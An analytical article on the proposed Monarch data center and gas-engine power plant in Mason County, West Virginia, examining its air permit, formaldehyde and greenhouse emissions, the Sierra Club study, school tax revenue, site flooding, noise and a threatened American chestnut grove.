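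Nscale probably did not yet have its permit in early December. On December 1, Meadows still called the plant "proposed" and cited only the preliminary review. Monarch's listing on WVDEP's permit page doesn't show whether the permit had been issued, because the page also still listed a project whose comment period had ended in July.

The department has taken longer to review other large plants. It took just over two years to review a gas plant in Maidsville, including about four months between the preliminary and final findings, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Final Determination for R14-0038* (2022). Monarch's application was less than eight months old in early December. If the state published its preliminary review in the fall and again takes four months to finish, Nscale would get the permit in early 2027. That would leave the company less than a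 year to install and test the engines for Anthropic's building.

### Formaldehyde and the catalysts

The 619 tons of hazardous air pollutants, including 299 tons of formaldehyde, are the plant's potential to emit, the most it could release in a year under its permit limits. Federal law treats a plant as a major source if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one hazardous air pollutant or 25 tons of all of them combined. Monarch's formaldehyde is about 30 times the first threshold, and its total is about 25 times the second. A company may build a major source, but its engines have to meet stricter federal standards.

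When natural gas burns, its main ingredient, methane, turns into several other compounds, including formaldehyde, before becoming carbon dioxide and water. In the middle of an engine's cylinder, the flame is hot enough to complete this process. Near the cooler walls and in the narrow gap around the piston, the flame goes out early, and some formaldehyde escapes with the exhaust. Large gas engines usually run with extra air, which keeps the flame cooler. This produces less nitrogen oxide but leaves more formaldehyde and unburned methane.

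An oxidation catalyst can remove most of the formaldehyde. The exhaust flows through a honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum, where formaldehyde and carbon monoxide react with leftover oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The catalyst removes little methane, which is much harder to break down. The selective catalytic reduction equipment in AIPCorp's engine order uses ammonia or urea to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

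The 299-ton figure must already include the effect of very good catalysts. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard estimate for this kind of engine is 0.0528 pounds of formaldehyde per million Btu of gas, before any treatment. At that rate, 864 engines running all year would emit about 4,500 tons, so the catalysts have to remove about 93%. If they aged and removed only 87%, emissions would double, so regular exhaust testing is more important than the exact number in the permit.

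Using engines instead of large turbines would give Nscale power sooner but expose the neighbors to more formaldehyde. Turbines burn gas more completely, and the agency estimates that they emit about 75 times less formaldehyde per unit of gas. A turbine plant making the same electricity would emit about 40 tons of formaldehyde without any catalyst.

Meadows gives no figure for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, but emissions can be roughly estimated from the size of the engines. Modern gas engines typically release about 0.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour before treatment, which usually removes 90% to 95% of that.

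| Pollutant | Potential emissions, first phase | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Up to 11 million tons a year | Permit application, according to Measured AI |
| Nitrogen oxides | About 700 to 1,500 tons a year | Estimate from the engines' size |
| All hazardous air pollutants | About 619 tons a year | State's preliminary review |
| Formaldehyde alone | About 299 tons a year | State's preliminary review |

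How much formaldehyde people would breathe depends not only on the tons emitted per year but also on the height of the exhaust stacks, the wind and the distance to the nearest homes. Sunlight breaks formaldehyde down within hours. A useful public map would show the expected concentrations at nearby houses and schools, including on still winter nights, when the exhaust disperses slowly.

### The Sierra Club study

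West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026) reported on November 19 that a new Sierra Club study had identified Monarch as a likely major source of pollution if built as planned. The study, *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution*, covers data center projects across the country. The projects could add 680 million tons of greenhouse gases, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Sierra Club report says AI data centers could undo 15 years* (2026). If that is an annual figure, Monarch's first phase would account for about 1.6% of it.

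Meadows writes that the study puts Monarch among the data centers with the highest potential emissions in the country. An earlier Sierra Club analysis placed it among the twelve data center projects with on-site power that would probably emit the most carbon dioxide.

Potential emissions are a sensible measure for this study because most of the projects have no actual emissions to count. But they don't account for the chance that a project never gets built, which is a real possibility for Monarch while Nscale lacks the money. A ranking by total emissions also puts large projects near the top even if they are fairly clean for their size. Per unit of electricity, Monarch would emit a little over half as much greenhouse gas as a coal plant, but about 50% more than the best gas turbines.

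Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, replied that the Sierra Club acknowledges limitations to the study. He also said the maximums were in line with, and "in some cases below", what existing power plants already emit.

That comparison is fair for greenhouse gases. A 2-gigawatt coal plant running 60% of the time would emit about 11 million tons a year, the same as Monarch's maximum, and West Virginia has coal plants of about that size. The comparison is probably fair for nitrogen oxides too, but Monarch would emit far less sulfur dioxide and soot than a coal plant.

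The comparison doesn't hold for formaldehyde. By the Environmental Protection Agency's standard estimate, a coal plant burning 3 million tons of coal a year releases less than half a ton of it. Coal plants emit other hazardous pollutants, such as mercury and acid gases, but people near Monarch would breathe formaldehyde, which existing power plants hardly emit. Monarch's pollution would also add to that of existing plants, because an off-grid plant doesn't replace any plant that supplies the public.

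### Would the real emissions be lower?

Meadows argues that the Sierra Club "goes too far" in ranking Monarch before it has run, and that actual data would be better than estimates. Real emissions usually are lower than potential ones. A fact sheet from the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection gives both for Pleasants Energy, a gas turbine plant elsewhere in the state:

| Pollutant | Potential, tons a year | Actual in 2024, tons | Actual as a share of potential |
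|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 471 | 48 | 10% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 474 | 342 | 72% |
| Fine particles | 83 | 43 | 52% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 13.8 | 7.0 | 51% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 30 | 18 | 61% |
| All hazardous air pollutants | 8.7 | 5.7 | 65% |

One plant isn't enough to establish a general rule, and Monarch would run differently. Pleasants Energy sells to the grid and can shut down when prices are low, while Monarch's engines would be the only power supply for computers that Anthropic is paying to use around the clock.

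Monarch's design gives a better estimate of formaldehyde emissions, because even at peak the campus would need only 83% of what its engines could produce. If the permit figure assumes that every engine runs nearly all year, emissions should stay below about 250 tons, and would be about 200 tons if average demand were 80% of the peak. Worn catalysts or frequent starts could raise emissions.

Meadows is right that 299 tons probably overstates what the first phase would emit, but the real figure would still be about 20 times the federal threshold of 10 tons. To get below that threshold, Nscale would have to run the plant at about 3% of the permitted level. The state also can't wait for actual data, because it has to decide on the permit before there are any. Meadows sensibly asks the state to explain how it will verify compliance. The state could require continuous monitoring where possible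 and publish the exhaust tests for each group of engines.

The figures also cover only the first phase. If Nscale reached 8 gigawatts with the same engines and catalysts, the potential emissions would be nearly four times as high, or about 1,100 tons of formaldehyde and 41 million tons of greenhouse gases.

### Carbon capture

Nscale has announced no plan to capture carbon dioxide from Monarch's engines. Only the permit for the biomass plant remains from the earlier plan. The plant was to burn plant material for electricity and include a carbon capture unit. The permit applicant, MGS CNP 1, was a subsidiary of Fidelis, and the site was just north of the Mason County Airport, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2025).

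The state approved the biomass plant's permit about two months before AIPCorp announced its order for gas engines. There appears to be no public statement on whether Nscale now controls the permit or intends to use it. Even if Nscale built the biomass plant, the plant's capture unit would not treat the exhaust from the gas engines. At the 75 megawatts planned in 2023, the biomass plant would have less than 4% of the capacity of Monarch's gas plant.

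Adding carbon capture to the engines later would be difficult. Nscale would have to collect the exhaust from hundreds of engines, separate out carbon dioxide that makes up only a few percent of it, and find somewhere to store up to 10 million tons a year. Capture would also use a good deal of the plant's heat and electricity. Nscale's published schedule and budget don't appear to allow for capture, so it is safest to assume that the first phase will release all its carbon dioxide.

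### Jobs and school money

Daniel Shapiro, who runs the project for Nscale, said in April that 700 people would work at the campus in its first phase, Ross reported. That would be a lot of jobs for a county of about 25,000 people, though some workers would probably commute from Ohio or neighboring counties. The number is plausible for three very large data centers and a power plant with 864 engines to maintain.

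Nscale plans to invest $69 billion, or about $100 million for each permanent job. The first phase of the hydrogen plant would have created one permanent job for every $16 million. Construction will employ more people for a few years, and Jenkins reported in September that hiring was continuing.

The schools stand to gain more than the workers. The treasurer's estimate of $90 million a year covers Monarch and Project Tamarack, the $12 billion data center that Starwood Digital Ventures plans about 10 miles south of Monarch. According to Meadows, it excludes any additional phases. Mason County has roughly 4,000 pupils, so $90 million would be more than $20,000 per pupil, which is more than the average American school district's total spending per pupil.

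The state's tax formula allows a rough check of the estimate. School excess and bond levies take 38.8% of the tax on a data center in Mason County. If the whole $90 million came from those levies, the two projects would have to pay about $232 million a year in property tax, of which the county government would get nearly $50 million.

West Virginia taxes property on 60% of its value. At a combined rate of about 2.4%, roughly what businesses there pay, $232 million in tax implies taxable property worth about $16 billion. The two companies plan to invest $81 billion, so the treasurer's office seems to have counted only about a fifth of it. That looks cautious, but it may reflect how fast computers lose value, because tax on the chips would fall each year until the owner replaced them.

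Several things would have to go right for the schools to get the money:

- Nscale has to build the first phase. Monarch makes up about 85% of the planned investment in the two projects, so if taxable value follows investment, Tamarack alone would bring the schools only about $13 million a year.
- Voters have to keep renewing the school excess levy. They did so in November, but West Virginia allows such levies for at most five years at a time.
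- Nscale has to pay ordinary property tax, not a smaller negotiated amount.

In a 2026 article, *DATA CENTERS IN THE MOUNTAIN STATE*, the Sierra Club objects that the 2025 law sends 70% of the tax to Charleston, the state capital. That figure, like West Virginia Watch's similar one, is wrong for Mason County.

Meadows connects the money to a proposal to close six elementary schools in Kanawha County. Monarch would do almost nothing for those schools, because the levies stay in Mason County. But the proposed closures illustrate how much a large new taxpayer can be worth to a county that is losing pupils.

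Preservati argues more broadly that West Virginia also suffers from obesity, heart disease, diabetes and drug overdoses, and that better jobs would improve people's health. This is partly right, because poverty is bad for health, but the people who get the jobs may not be the ones who live closest to the exhaust. Someone with asthma in a house beside the campus would gain little from a higher average income in the county. The county could spend some of the new revenue on air monitors and health care near the plant, so that the people most exposed to the pollution get at least part of the benefit.

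Tamarack makes both sides of this calculation harder to estimate. Its $12 billion could pay for 600 to 1,200 megawatts of data center buildings at the usual $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, or for much less capacity if that sum also covers the chips. It is unclear whether Starwood will also burn gas on site. If it does, residents would have good reason to ask for a study of the two plants' combined pollution.

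### Floods, buyouts and noise

The best-documented harm so far is flooding. In July, WVDEP found that rain had overwhelmed the site's stormwater and erosion controls, which contributed to flooding and left sediment in a neighboring residential area (Schulz, 2026, *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding*). The department ordered Nscale to repair and strengthen the controls immediately.

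Woods and fields soak up much of the rain, but bare, compacted soil sheds most of it. An inch of rain on the 80.8-acre pad for the power plant alone is about 2.2 million gallons. Builders normally dig ponds to hold the water while the mud settles, and these have to be large enough for a heavy storm.

The repairs may not have been enough. Heavy storms in September sent water and debris from the site onto nearby properties again, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the 404 Media report. Nscale told a local television station it would pay for the damage. It also wants to buy houses near the site, but some of the owners don't want to sell.

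A buyout can be fair to a family that wants to leave, especially if the price reflects the house's value before construction began. It is less voluntary than it looks if the alternative is repeated flooding followed by years of living next to a power plant. Homeowners who stay may also struggle to sell to anyone but Nscale.

Noise will become an issue later. The Sierra Club article criticizes data centers for their noise and light. At Monarch, the noise would come from the engines and cooling fans. If 864 equally loud engines stood at the same distance from a house, they would be about 29 decibels louder than one engine, which most people would hear as seven or eight times as loud. Engine hall walls and good silencers can greatly reduce the noise, but the county can't set noise limits, so it has to rely on Nscale to install them. Nscale could reassure people by promising a maximum noise level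 at the property line and publishing the measurements.

The same article says data centers can warm the air up to six miles away. At peak, Monarch would release about 4.7 gigawatts of heat, including waste heat from the engines, so some warming right beside it is plausible. Noticeable warming six miles away would be surprising, because large power plants already release similar amounts of heat.

Residents elsewhere in the state also complain that nobody has answered basic questions. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked* quotes Margolies, who lives near a gas-powered project planned in Tucker County. She points out that West Virginia has never had a data center on this scale, so "we actually don't know" what the economic effects will be. The effects in Mason County are also unknown, which makes both the treasurer's estimate and the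 opponents' fears uncertain.

### The chestnut grove

In October the campus drew national attention over 15 to 20 American chestnut trees at the former Clements State Nursery, which is inside the planned site. Early in the twentieth century, a fungus from Asia began killing almost all of the billions of American chestnuts in the eastern United States. The nursery kept a few that showed promising resistance. Mark Double, a past president of the state chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation, told 404 Media that the fungus has infected all the remaining trees but most have survived for 35 years. The chapter has gathered nuts there for more than a decade.

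The claim on social media that bulldozers were lined up to destroy the grove after November 1 seems to have been a rumor. A representative of Goldberry Grove, the local orchard whose post spread the claim, declined to give 404 Media a source on the record for the bulldozers or the date. Nscale said it had always planned to make the trees part of the campus.

But the rumor was based on a real threat to the trees. The state still planned to move them to another part of the property in late 2027, while they were dormant and under an arborist's supervision. Amy Metheny, a forest pathologist for the chestnut foundation's state chapter, said the move would kill them within two to five years. The governor's office replied that the state agriculture department expects the trees to keep dying where they are. It said moving them with proper care may improve their health, though it expects some losses.

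Metheny's warning deserves a lot of weight because moving a mature tree cuts off most of its roots, and these trees are already sick. They have also lived with the fungus for 35 years, which weakens the state's argument that they are dying anyway. In May 2024 the chestnut foundation's newsletter quoted the state's commerce secretary, James Bailey, as promising that the trees would remain and the state would care for them.

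Nscale told 404 Media that it did not yet own the nursery, which explains why the state was announcing the plan. The governor's office said the previous administration had signed a binding purchase option in 2023. The state therefore probably can't refuse to sell, but it could ask Nscale to leave the trees alone. Twenty trees need about one acre out of more than 2,000. Fencing them off would be cheaper than moving them and much safer, unless they stand exactly where a building has to go. The foundation could also graft cuttings onto young rootstock elsewhere before late 2027, which would preserve the trees' genes even if the move killed them.
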